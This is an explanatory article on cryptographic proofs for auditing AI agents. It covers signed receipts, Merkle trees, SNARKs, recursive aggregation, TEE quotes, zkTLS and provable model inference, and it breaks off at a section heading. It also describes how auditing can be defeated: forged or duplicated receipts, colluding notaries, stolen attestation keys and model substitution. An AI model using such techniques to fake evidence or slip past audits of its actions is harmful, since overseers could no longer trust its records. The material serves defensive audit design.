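# Succinct proofs for combining many agent attestations: recursive zero-knowledge proofs and proof aggregation

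## Background: attestations, succinct proofs and who checks whom

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by sending emails, editing code or placing orders. An attestation is a statement about an agent or its action, with cryptographic evidence of who or what vouches for it. The simplest kind is a receipt, a signed record of one action. Succinct proofs are cryptographic techniques that let one party run a long computation and produce a short file, which anyone can use to confirm quickly that the result is right. If the computation consists of checking millions of attestations, others can check the short file instead of each attestation.

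The theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Working software came much later, mostly from the blockchain industry, as a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* recounts. (a16z crypto is the blockchain arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also writes proof software, so it has a stake in the comparisons it publishes.)

### A fleet and its auditor

A company might run thousands of agents for its customers that together make 100 million calls a day to outside services, such as mail gateways and payment processors. Each call produces a signed receipt. An outside auditor wants to verify that the receipts are genuine and that the actions they record followed the company's rules, without receiving the receipts themselves.

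*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol for such receipts. The service that receives an agent's call signs a record containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, short fingerprints of the input and output, the outcome and the time. Each receipt is 467 bytes, and a laptop took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. For the fleet, a day's receipts would fill 47 gigabytes and take 7.8 hours of processor time to check, or about one hour of elapsed time if the work were spread evenly over the laptop's eight cores.

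An auditor could cope with checking those signatures, so the case for a succinct proof has to rest on other grounds. Receipts reveal when and how often each customer's agents act, which the company may have no right to pass on; Figuera's protocol encrypts receipts so that only the agent's owner can read them. Receipts also hold only fingerprints of inputs and outputs, so to test a rule such as "no payment above 1,000 euros" an auditor would also need the underlying data, which are bulkier and more sensitive. Finally, a regulator, an insurer and several hundred customers may all want the same assurance, and without a proof each would have to receive and check the same 47 gigabytes.

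None of the parties trusts all the others. An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence because, as Figuera points out, an attacker who hijacks the agent also controls the code that writes its log. The operator, here the company, therefore has reason to distrust its agents. It also does not want the auditor to see customer data. The aggregator collects the receipts and combines them into one proof. It may be the operator itself or a contractor with spare processors. The auditor distrusts the agents, the operator and the aggregator.

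The auditor only has to trust the cryptography, and trust that the services that signed the receipts guarded their keys and did not collude with the operator. A dishonest aggregator cannot get a false statement accepted, but it can refuse to work, and it can leave out receipts if the statement does not forbid that. It also sees the receipts, so an operator that hires a contractor to aggregate them has to trust that contractor with their contents.

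Who signs an attestation matters as much as the signature. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it states its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records settle which claim.

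### Hashes, trees, signatures and commitments

A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, outputs 256 bits. In hexadecimal, its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, or to work back from an output to an unpredictable input, so anyone who keeps a file's hash can detect any later change to the file. Some logs chain their records together with hashes. In *Mandato* (2026), a system that enforces signed mandates on agents, each record $r_i$ gets the hash $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$, where $\|$ means "joined to", so an edit to an old record changes every hash after it.

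A Merkle tree arranges hashes in pairs. With four receipts, let $h_i = H(r_i)$ and compute

$$\rho = H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\big).$$

The Merkle root $\rho$ is a single value that fixes the whole list. To show that $r_3$ is in it, the prover sends $r_3$, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$, and the verifier recomputes $\rho$ with three hashes. The number of extra values grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a proof for 100 million receipts needs 27 of them, or 864 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to agent logs, cites an older design that needed about 3 kilobytes for 80 million events. Both proofs are small, but each covers only one receipt. Such a proof shows that the receipt is on the list, not that it is genuine, because a tree can also be built over forged receipts.

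Digital signatures let people detect forgery. For example, a payment service holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It signs "agent 4711 paid 20 euros at 10:02" with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone changes 20 to 200, the check fails.

A commitment fixes a value now and lets its owner reveal it later. To commit to a payment of 20 euros, the service publishes $H(20 \,\|\, r)$, where $r$ is a long random value it keeps secret. The service cannot later claim that the amount was 30, and $r$ prevents anyone from finding the amount by hashing every plausible sum. In a polynomial commitment, the prover publishes a short value that fixes a polynomial $f$, and can later prove what $f(z)$ is at any point $z$ the verifier names. Since two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, checking one random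 point almost always tells them apart.

### What a SNARK guarantees

SNARK stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Its starting point is a relation $R(x, w)$, a yes-or-no test on two inputs. The public input $x$ is what the verifier sees, and the witness $w$ is what only the prover needs to hold. For the fleet, a simple choice would be

$$x = (\rho, n, K), \qquad w = (r_1, \sigma_1, \dots, r_n, \sigma_n),$$

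where $\rho$ is a Merkle root, $n$ the number of receipts, $K$ a list of accepted public keys and $\sigma_i$ the signature on receipt $r_i$. The relation holds if the receipts hash to $\rho$ and every signature is valid under a key in $K$.

*Prezta* (2026), a system for proving that a remote machine applied its authorization rules correctly, describes a SNARK as three algorithms. The setup algorithm takes a security parameter $\lambda$ and outputs a proving key $pk$ and a verification key $vk$. The prover computes a proof $\pi$ from $pk$, $x$ and $w$. The verifier computes $V(vk, x, \pi)$, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", without using $w$.

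In a proof system, completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness always succeeds. Auditors use the word to mean that the log contains every action, which no SNARK can guarantee by itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, describes a recorder that protects the events that reach it, and lists completeness in the auditors' sense as a non-goal.

Soundness means that if $x$ has no valid witness, a prover with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept. (The word "argument" in the acronym refers to this limit on the prover's power.) ZKProof (2022), a community standardisation effort, gives an example of how small "negligible" can be. Suppose an attacker with a million-dollar budget has a chance below $2^{-128}$ of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 output within five years, and the security analysis of a proof system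 shows that the attacker's chance of faking a proof is at most eight times that of finding such a pair. The chance of faking a proof is then below $2^{-125}$.

For receipts, plain soundness is close to worthless. A valid signature exists for every message under every proper public key, in the sense that some string of bits would pass the check, whether or not the service ever produced it. "There are valid signatures on these receipts" is therefore true of invented receipts as well. The auditor needs to know that the prover actually had the signatures, and this is what knowledge soundness adds. For every efficient prover $\mathcal{A}$ there must be an extractor $\mathcal{E}$, an algorithm with access to the prover's inner workings, that outputs a witness alongside the proof $\pi^*$, such that

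$$\Pr\big[V(vk, x, \pi^*) = 1 \ \text{and}\ (x, w) \notin R\big] \le \mathsf{negl}(\lambda).$$

So if a proof passes, a valid witness could be extracted. Because forging a signature is infeasible, the signatures in that witness came from someone who held the private keys.

Zero-knowledge protects the prover. It requires a simulator, an algorithm that has no access to the witness $w$ but whose output no efficient observer can distinguish from a real proof. Since an observer could run the simulator themselves, they learn nothing about $w$ from a real proof.

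A succinct proof is short and fast to check, though authors disagree about how short and how fast. Many require both proof size and checking time to grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the computation's size, and some require proofs of constant size. In its list of misconceptions, a16z crypto calls a proof succinct if its size grows more slowly than the computation, and uses a separate term, "work-saving", if its checking time does. The distinction is useful when choosing a system, because some systems have short proofs that still take time proportional to the size of the whole statement to verify.

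Many proofs called "zero-knowledge" are succinct but not zero-knowledge. a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* reports that most zkVMs, systems that prove the run of an ordinary program, do not hide the witness unless their users "wrap" the proof in a second one that does. Wrapping takes more computation and often requires a trusted setup, in which someone must generate the keys honestly and destroy the secrets behind them. Other methods add less overhead. a16z crypto made its own zkVM, Jolt, zero-knowledge by adding about 3 kilobytes to each proof. *Prezta* needs only soundness and succinctness and deliberately omits zero-knowledge, which is reasonable where the data are not secret. An operator that adopted proofs to keep its receipts private does need zero-knowledge, and a product with "zk" in its name may not provide it.

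### From a program to a handful of equations

A prover cannot work with a rule written in English or in a programming language. It needs equations over a finite field, the whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. One way to get them is to build a circuit by hand, a network of additions and multiplications that performs the test. Take the rule that no payment exceeds 1,000 euros, and let $v$ be the amount, which other equations already hold between 0 and $2^{32}$. The prover supplies ten extra numbers $b_0, \dots, b_9$ that must satisfy

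$$b_j(1 - b_j) = 0 \ \text{ for each } j, \qquad 1000 - v = \sum_{j=0}^{9} 2^j b_j.$$

The equations on the left force every $b_j$ to be 0 or 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 1,023. A payment of 20 euros passes because 980 fits in ten bits. For a payment of 1,200 euros, the left side of the last equation is $-200$, which modulo $p$ is $p - 200$, a number too large for ten bits. Each equation sets the product of two linear expressions equal to a third, the format that ZKProof calls a rank-1 constraint system.

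A zkVM spares the developer this work. The developer writes an ordinary program, for example in Rust, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a simple processor, usually one with the open RISC-V design. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) notes that each RISC-V instruction takes more equations than an instruction designed for proofs, but that RISC-V has mature compilers.

The zkVM runs the program and writes the state of the machine after every step into a table, the execution trace. As *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains, equations then tie the table to the rules of the processor. An addition instruction must satisfy $rd = rs_1 + rs_2 \pmod{2^{32}}$, where $rs_1$ and $rs_2$ are the inputs and $rd$ is the result. In a large enough field this can become

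$$rs_1 + rs_2 = rd + 2^{32} k, \qquad k(1-k) = 0,$$

together with a check that $rd$ lies below $2^{32}$. Everything depends on having all the equations. Without $k(1-k)=0$ a dishonest prover could choose $k$ freely and make 2 + 2 come out as any number below $2^{32}$. Other constraints connect one row to the next, and lookup constraints match entries between tables, as *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) sets out; a separate read-only table holds the program itself.

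A day's trace may have billions of rows, and the verifier cannot read them. This is where polynomials come in. The prover treats each column as a polynomial whose value at the $i$-th of $N$ agreed points is the entry in row $i$. An equation that should hold in every row then becomes a polynomial $C(X)$ that should be zero at all $N$ points. That is the case exactly when

$$C(X) = Q(X)\, Z(X)$$

for some polynomial $Q$, where $Z$ is the polynomial that vanishes at just those points. The rest follows the outline in *EPF Study Group #3* (2026), a set of teaching slides. The prover commits to the columns and to $Q$. The verifier picks a random point $z$, the prover opens the commitments there, and the verifier checks that $C(z) = Q(z)Z(z)$. If the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most $d$, they agree at a random point with probability at most $d/p$. One false entry anywhere in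 the table thus spoils the equation at nearly every point.

### Removing the conversation

The check works only if the verifier picks $z$ after the prover has committed. This requires a live exchange, which doesn't work for an auditor who opens the file months later, or for several hundred customers who each want to check the file. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the exchange by having the prover compute the verifier's random choice as a hash of everything the prover has sent so far.

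A small proof of knowledge shows why this is safe. The arithmetic is modulo 23 with $g = 2$, whose powers repeat after 11 steps. The prover's secret is $w = 7$ and the public input is $x = 2^7 \bmod 23 = 13$.

1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends $a = 2^5 \bmod 23 = 9$.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say $c = 3$.
3. The prover replies with $s = 5 + 3 \cdot 7 \bmod 11 = 4$.
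4. The verifier checks that $g^s = a\,x^c$. Here both sides equal 16.

A cheating prover who knew in advance that $c$ would be 3 could choose any $s$ and then calculate an $a$ to fit. A random challenge prevents this, and so does $c = H(x, a)$, because each new $a$ gives a new $c$. The example also shows how an extractor recovers the secret key. If the prover can answer a second challenge for the same $a$, say $c' = 5$ with $s' = 7$, then $(s - s')/(c - c') \bmod 11$ gives the key, 7, so anyone able to answer both challenges could have computed it.

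Including a message $m$ in the hash, so that $c = H(x, a, m)$, makes the pair $(a, s)$ a digital signature on $m$. Ed25519, the scheme used to sign Figuera's receipts, is of this kind. Such a signature is a small non-interactive proof that the signer knows the secret key, and a SNARK extends the idea to any computation.

The method weakens security. A cheating prover can privately test billions of variants against a hash, whereas a live verifier allows one attempt per conversation and sees each failure. The chance that any single attempt succeeds must therefore be far smaller with a hash. Security proofs also treat the hash as a truly random function, which no real hash is, and researchers have found attacks on some constructions that exploit the difference.

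### Batching, aggregation and recursion

Three ways of handling many checks at once often go by the same name. Batch verification is a shortcut for a verifier who has all the data. With $n$ signatures of the kind just described, the verifier can choose random weights $t_i$ and test a single equation,

$$g^{\sum t_i s_i} = \prod_i a_i^{t_i}\, x_i^{t_i c_i},$$

in place of $n$ separate ones. This saves arithmetic, but the verifier still has to receive every signature and hash every message, so the fleet's auditor is still downloading 47 gigabytes.

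With aggregation, an aggregator reads every attestation in the auditor's place and produces a smaller object for the auditor to check. Some methods merge only the signatures, so the verifier still needs every message, which would help this auditor little. A SNARK for the relation $R$ above replaces both the signatures and the messages.

Recursion is one form of aggregation. The verifier's algorithm $V$ is itself a program, so a second SNARK can prove that $V$ accepted a proof. Suppose the aggregator splits the day's receipts into 1,000 batches of 100,000 and makes one leaf proof for each. It can then join proofs in pairs by proving the statement "I know $\rho_1, \pi_1, \rho_2, \pi_2$ such that $V$ accepts both proofs and $\rho = H(\rho_1 \| \rho_2)$". After ten rounds, one proof and one root are left. The leaf proofs do not depend on each other, so a thousand machines can make them at the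 same time, and no machine has to hold the full trace.

Succinct proofs save the verifier work by giving the prover more. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* estimates that proving a program's run takes roughly 10,000 times as much work as running it, down from millions of times four years earlier. The resulting proof is under 100 kilobytes. a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* sets a deliberately generous upper limit of 16 milliseconds for checking a proof in a serious system. The extra proving work isn't worthwhile for a single auditor who may see the receipts, since they could check them directly in an hour on a laptop. It becomes more worthwhile with each additional party who wants to check, and if the receipts cannot leave the company, an outside auditor doesn't have the option of checking them directly.

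## Choosing what each agent attests

A combined proof is no better evidence than the attestations it combines. If an operator holds the key that signs its agents' receipts and uses it to sign a million fake ones, a SNARK over those receipts will still verify, because every signature is valid. The audit's designer therefore has to decide what each agent attests, and who vouches for it, before choosing a proof system.

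An auditor looking at the 20-euro payment that agent 4711 made at 10:02 might ask whether the payment happened, whether the approved agent program ordered it, or whether the language model that the operator advertises made the decision. A receipt from the payment service is good evidence that the payment happened, but it doesn't show which program or model was behind it. Evidence about the program or model takes more work to produce.

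### Receipts from the gateway or the tool

A gateway is a program through which all of an agent's outgoing calls pass. The operator can have it sign a receipt for every call without anyone else's permission. The gateway can also record the calls it blocked, which no outside service would know about. However, the operator usually runs the gateway and holds its key, so the receipts protect the record against a hijacked agent but not against the operator. If the operator hands over a Merkle root every hour, it cannot change the records for earlier hours undetected, though it can still enter false records before handing over the next root.

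The operator cannot produce a receipt from the payment service on its own. This kind of receipt, which includes Figuera's, requires the fewest resources of any available evidence. It shows that whoever holds the service's key recorded the call. It doesn't show what made the call, because an employee using the agent's credentials would have received the same receipt. The larger obstacle is that every service the agents use has to agree to sign receipts.

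Collecting both kinds exposes gaps that neither reveals alone. If the gateway signed for 1,000 calls to the payment service in a day and the service signed for 1,003, then at least three calls bypassed the gateway, or the gateway dropped them from its record.

### Hardware quotes

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation from the machine's owner and encrypts the program's memory. Intel's SGX and TDX are examples, and some recent graphics chips have a similar mode. When the hardware loads a program, it hashes the code to produce the program's measurement. The program can request a quote, a statement containing the measurement and a short field for the program's own data (64 bytes on Intel's chips). The hardware signs the quote with an attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer.

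The short field connects the quote to the agent's actions. If the agent program writes the hash of the payment order into this field, the quote shows that a program with this measurement, running on genuine hardware, issued the order. The program can also put 10,000 actions into a Merkle tree and write the root into the field, so that one quote of a few kilobytes covers them all. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of running a model inside such hardware at 0 to 30%.

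A measurement is only a hash, so the auditor must get the source code, compile it, check that the hash matches, and then judge whether the code does what it should. Many agents are also thin programs that send prompts to a model on someone else's servers, and a quote for such an agent covers only the program, not the model.

The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine. Starting in 2025, academic teams showed that inexpensive equipment attached between a server's processor and its memory can reveal attestation keys. The affected processors encrypt data sent to memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and the researchers recovered keys from these patterns. Anyone with such a key can sign a quote for any measurement, including that of a program that never ran. Chip makers generally do not promise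 that their products will resist physical attacks like these.

That position may be reasonable for a customer who fears remote hackers, but it is a poor fit for an audit because the machine's owner is often the party under suspicion. One remedy is to run the agents in an unrelated cloud provider's data centre and accept quotes only from processors known to be there. The auditor then relies on that provider to keep the operator away from the hardware.

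### Proving that quotes are valid

An auditor who wants to check quotes directly has to verify several signatures for each and parse certificates in an elaborate format. Quotes can also identify individual machines, which an operator may not want to disclose. Both problems go away if the aggregator checks the quotes inside a zkVM, and existing verification libraries can often serve as the program. For each quote, that program

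1. verifies the quote's signature under the attestation key,
2. follows the certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key,
3. looks up the certificates and the firmware version in the manufacturer's lists of revoked keys and known flaws,
4. compares the measurement with the approved one, and
5. adds the program's own data field to a Merkle tree.

The quotes and certificates are the witness. The public input is

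$$x = (K_{\text{root}}, m, \ell, \rho, n),$$

where $K_{\text{root}}$ is the manufacturer's root key, $m$ the approved measurement, $\ell$ a hash of the lists used in step 3, $\rho$ the Merkle root and $n$ the number of quotes. The auditor needs $\ell$ because a dishonest aggregator could otherwise use an old list, from before the manufacturer revoked a stolen key.

The output is a leaf proof, which an aggregator can combine with leaf proofs over receipts or over quotes from other chips. Blockchain developers already prove quote checks this way because running the full check on a blockchain is expensive. However, a quote forged with a stolen attestation key passes all five steps, so it still yields a valid proof until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key.

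### Proven web sessions

If a service does not sign receipts, the operator can still try to prove what the service sent. Agents mostly reach outside services over HTTPS, which uses the TLS protocol to encrypt and authenticate the connection. A saved TLS session is not evidence of what the server sent, because the server signs only part of the opening handshake. After that, both sides encrypt and authenticate their messages with shared keys, so an operator who has those keys can invent a reply from the server and encrypt it correctly.

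The family of techniques known as zkTLS closes this gap. In the version that Grigor and colleagues use, which they call Web Proofs, a third party called a notary joins the session:

1. The operator's software and the notary carry out the handshake together, and each ends up with only a share of the session keys.
2. They process the messages jointly by multi-party computation, a technique for computing on combined secrets without revealing them. Neither can complete the session alone, and only the operator's software sees the plain text.
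3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The operator reveals the parts that matter, such as "paid: 20.00", and keeps passwords and other secrets hidden.

The result shows that a particular server sent a particular reply. It consists of a short signed commitment and whatever text the operator reveals. Grigor and colleagues found that sessions typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. The overhead grows with the length of the messages and does not depend on how much computation the server did to answer them.

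The auditor has to trust both the server and the notary. An operator that runs the notary, or colludes with it, can forge any session. The notary learns neither the contents of the session nor the server's identity, so an independent organisation can act as notary without becoming a privacy risk. Operators can also split the notary's role among several organisations or run the notary inside a TEE.

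When zkTLS is used on a call to a language model, it shows that the model provider's server returned the text. The verifier still has to trust the provider's claim about which model produced it.

### FlashProve: proving the model's run

A proof of the model's computation removes the need to take the provider's word. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the proof-software company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the reason for building it. A routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the reply, and neither can be reliably detected from the quality of the text.

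A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every possible next token. Let $W$ be the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and let $f_W$ be the function that computes the scores. The provider publishes a commitment $c$ to $W$. For a prompt and reply $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the proof then shows that the provider knows weights $W$ that match $c$ and satisfy

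$$t_i = \arg\max_v \, f_W(t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})_v$$

at each position $i$ under check. In words, the token in the reply is the one to which the committed model gave the highest score. Services often pick at random among the high-scoring tokens instead, and a proof for such a service would also have to fix the random numbers.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights. In many of Maverick's layers, a component called the router picks one of 128 sub-networks, called experts, to run alongside another that is always active, so each token uses only about 17 billion weights. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of the technical report, explains that the prover records which experts ran and proves that the router chose correctly, which makes the work proportional to the 17 billion weights in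 use. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture.

The provider spends about 39 minutes computing the commitment before the first proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests and that each client downloads 6.5 megabytes once. The prover runs on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. It loads the weights from that memory piece by piece.

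The team converted public weights, rounded to 4 bits each, into a model that computes only with whole numbers, and tested it on requests with a window of 1,024 tokens each. A single proof took about 58 seconds. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds because the requests share part of the work, giving the headline speed of 110 tokens a second. Larger batches add little speed. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, but warns that this size is unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

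The figure of 110 counts every token in the window, most of which belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token after the prompt. The team also ran a test that checked every token of the reply and, as 孙 reports, measured no difference in proving time. The speed in that test was 39.1 reply tokens a second.

Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify on 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one. That is faster than running a 400-billion-weight model on an ordinary processor, but much slower than the 16 milliseconds that a16z crypto sets as a generous limit. An auditor with 1,000 of these proofs would download almost 19 gigabytes and spend 4.7 hours checking them on 24 threads, so there is a strong case for combining them. But combining them also takes a lot of computation. If proving a computation in a general-purpose zkVM takes 10,000 times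 as much processor time as running it, as a16z crypto roughly estimates, proving a 21-second check would take about 58 hours, so an aggregator would want a purpose-built circuit.

Systems before FlashProve were slower or worked on smaller models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. On Maverick, the open-source system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, though it ran on a much smaller machine.

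### What FlashProve costs and where it stops

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. For the baseline, the team ran Maverick in 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and timed prefill, the stage in which a model reads its whole prompt at once. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time for a batch of 24 and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the multiple would probably be lower for requests with long replies.

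Even so, proving every call of the example fleet would occupy more than ten thousand H100s, so an auditor would more likely ask for proofs of a random sample. FlashProve suits sampling because the provider returns the reply first and proves it later, on separate machines, from a record of the request. 孙 notes that, because of this delay, a user may act on a tampered reply before anyone checks it, and that a later proof cannot undo a leak.

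The 1,024-token window is a more serious limit for agents, because instructions, tool descriptions and file contents often fill tens of thousands of tokens before an agent does anything. Longer windows may be close. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable declared a 16,000-token limit for a competing system in August 2026 and labelled its benchmarks alpha results.

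Differences in arithmetic can also make an honest reply fail the check. FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, but providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions can output different ones. To ensure that every honest reply passes, a provider has to serve the whole-number model that it proves.

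The software is still a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match. Anthropic described the release as "intermediate progress".

Providers could also use such proofs to show that a model did work that led to no action. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software patch and found no flaw. No receipt could show that, because nothing happened outside the model. At 39 reply tokens a second, the proof would take one H100 about seven hours. Such proofs show only that the computation took place, so they cannot rule out that the provider used other chips, or the same chips at other times, for undeclared work.

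### zkAgent: one proof for a whole transcript

FlashProve treats each request separately, but an agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, the tool returns a result, and the model reads it and continues. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the whole transcript at once.

This is possible because of the way in which language models use earlier text. At each position $i$, a step called attention computes a weighted sum

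$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ holds information about token $j$ and $a_{ij}$ says how much weight it gets. The sum stops at $i$, a restriction known as the causal mask, so later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. Running the model once over the finished transcript therefore gives, at every position, the same scores that it computed when it wrote the next token. One proof of that single run can check all the tokens, which also explains why FlashProve could check every reply token at no measurable extra cost. If each of 512 tokens needed its own proof over all the text before it, the proofs would cover 131,328 positions in place of 512.

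Rounding could break this equivalence. Proof systems compute with whole numbers, so the prover must scale and round the model's values. If the scale depended on the text, a token near the end could change the rounding near the beginning, and the single run would no longer match the original. Wang and colleagues derive the scale from the weights alone, and their method lets an honest prover succeed on every input.

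zkAgent requires a separate proof for each tool result in the transcript, because the model did not write these results and its scores cannot be used to verify them. If the result came from a web service, a zkTLS proof shows that the server sent it. If the tool is a program that the provider runs, a zkVM proof shows that the program produced this output from this input. zkAgent combines these proofs with the proof of the model's run into a single proof.

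On a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in all, which is 767 times as fast as *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Verification fell from 4,361 seconds to 0.42. Wang and colleagues also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified it in 0.28. Such fast verification makes the proofs much easier to combine than FlashProve's. But GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than Maverick, and the GPT-2 results do not show how the method would perform at that size.

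The figures in one proposed standard look odd beside these measurements. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) combines a security chip with a SNARK that shows an agent carried out its task correctly on an authorised model. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and it had an expiry date of 2 October 2026. Damodaran reports 187 milliseconds to make a proof and under 5 to check it, with a proof below 300 bytes in an envelope below 4 kilobytes, but does not state what computation was proved. FlashProve needs about 300 times as long on an H100, so the computation is very unlikely to have been a run of a large language model.

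The hardware half of the draft also covers less than its aims suggest, because it selects only the chip's record of the boot process and leaves out the agent program. Its sample SHA-256 hash has 65 hexadecimal digits, one more than SHA-256 produces, so at least that example did not come from working software. The draft shows how existing login protocols might carry an attestation, but an auditor should not rely on its performance figures.

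### Agents that call a model through an API

Many operators do not run a model themselves, so their agents send prompts to a provider through an API. Grigor and colleagues compared the options for this situation. Their framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), gives each agent an identity document that lists the model, the tools and how to verify each one. They treat the host, the party that runs the agent's program, as the adversary and assume that the model provider and the other services behave correctly.

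They estimate the cost of each method as a multiple of the ordinary cost:

- A TEE proxy, a protected program that relays calls and signs what it saw, costs about 1 time. It handles the messages in plain text, so a broken TEE exposes them, and the authors recommend it mainly for public data.
- Web Proofs cost 2 to 5 times.
- A committee that repeats the computation costs as many runs as it has members and needs an honest majority. A cheaper variant repeats the computation only if someone objects. Both require computations that give the same result every time.
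- Cryptographic proofs of the computation cost 100 to 10,000 times, and the authors considered them practical only for tiny models and tools.

They chose Web Proofs for calls that involve secrets and TEE proxies for public data. To try this out, they built a trading agent that uses both and proves each of its decisions.

VET's December 2025 verdict on cryptographic proofs is out of date. VET reported that such systems scaled only to models of about GPT-2's size, but eleven months later FlashProve handled 400 billion weights at a cost slightly below VET's range. VET's recommendation of Web Proofs for API agents still holds, but for other reasons. A provider would have to install FlashProve's prover and supply the proofs, whereas Web Proofs require no change by the provider. And if the auditor already trusts the provider to run the right model, as VET assumes, a proof that it did so adds nothing.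 FlashProve is useful when the auditor lacks that trust, or when the operator runs an open model on its own machines.

Grigor and colleagues also prove a result about mixing methods. If a set $\mathrm{Adv}_i$ contains the adversaries that the evidence for component $i$ withstands, then the evidence for the whole agent withstands

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{agent}} = \bigcap_i \mathrm{Adv}_i,$$

the adversaries that every component withstands. Suppose a trading agent has a FlashProve proof for its model and a notarised web session for its prices. An operator that colludes with the notary can feed the model a false price, and the proof will correctly show that the model responded to it. Paying for a stronger proof of the model gains little until the evidence for its inputs is about as hard to forge.

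The table below ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest by how hard each would be for a dishonest operator to fake. Stronger evidence does not necessarily cover more. For example, a proof of the model's computation is the hardest to fake, but only the payment service can attest that 20 euros changed hands.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the auditor must trust | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
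| Gateway receipt | The gateway recorded this call | The operator | Under 1 KB | Under 1 ms to check |
| Hardware quote | A program with a known hash produced this output | The chip maker and everyone with access to the machine | A few KB, for one action or a whole batch | 1 to 1.3 times the ordinary running cost |
| Proven web session | A particular server sent this reply | The notary and the server | A short signed commitment plus the revealed text | Typically under 3 times a direct call |
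| Tool receipt | The tool recorded this call | The tool's owner | 467 bytes | 0.28 ms to check |
| Proof of the model's computation (FlashProve) | The committed model gives this reply to this prompt | Nobody, if the cryptography and the verifier's code are sound | 18.78 MB per 1,024 tokens | 70 to 95 times the GPU time; 17 s to check |

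## Stating what the combined proof must show

A combined proof establishes only the statement that its designer wrote down, and a dishonest aggregator will look for the cheapest way to satisfy it. Take eight receipts from four agents, under the rule that no payment may exceed 1,000 euros:

| Agent | First receipt | Second receipt | Third receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pay 20 euros | pay 310 euros | |
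| B | send an email | pay 75 euros | |
| C | pay 640 euros | pay 1,200 euros | send an email |
| D | pay 90 euros | | |

Call them A1, A2 and so on. C2 breaks the rule, and the operator would like to hide it. Suppose the auditor asks for a proof that all eight signatures are valid:

$$\mathrm{Ver}(k_i, r_i, \sigma_i) = 1 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 8,$$

where $\mathrm{Ver}$ checks signature $\sigma_i$ on receipt $r_i$ under public key $k_i$. The aggregator can use A1 eight times. Every equation holds, so the proof verifies. A Merkle root does not help, because the aggregator can build the tree over eight copies of A1.

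This mistake has occurred in tough, a library for The Update Framework, which protects software updates by requiring signatures from several key holders. NIST's *CVE-2020-15093 Detail* describes a flaw that let an attacker reach the required number of signatures by repeating one valid signature. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2020-15093 tough* adds that someone with a single key could also make several different valid signatures, so rejecting identical signatures would not have been enough.

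### Registered keys and distinct receipts

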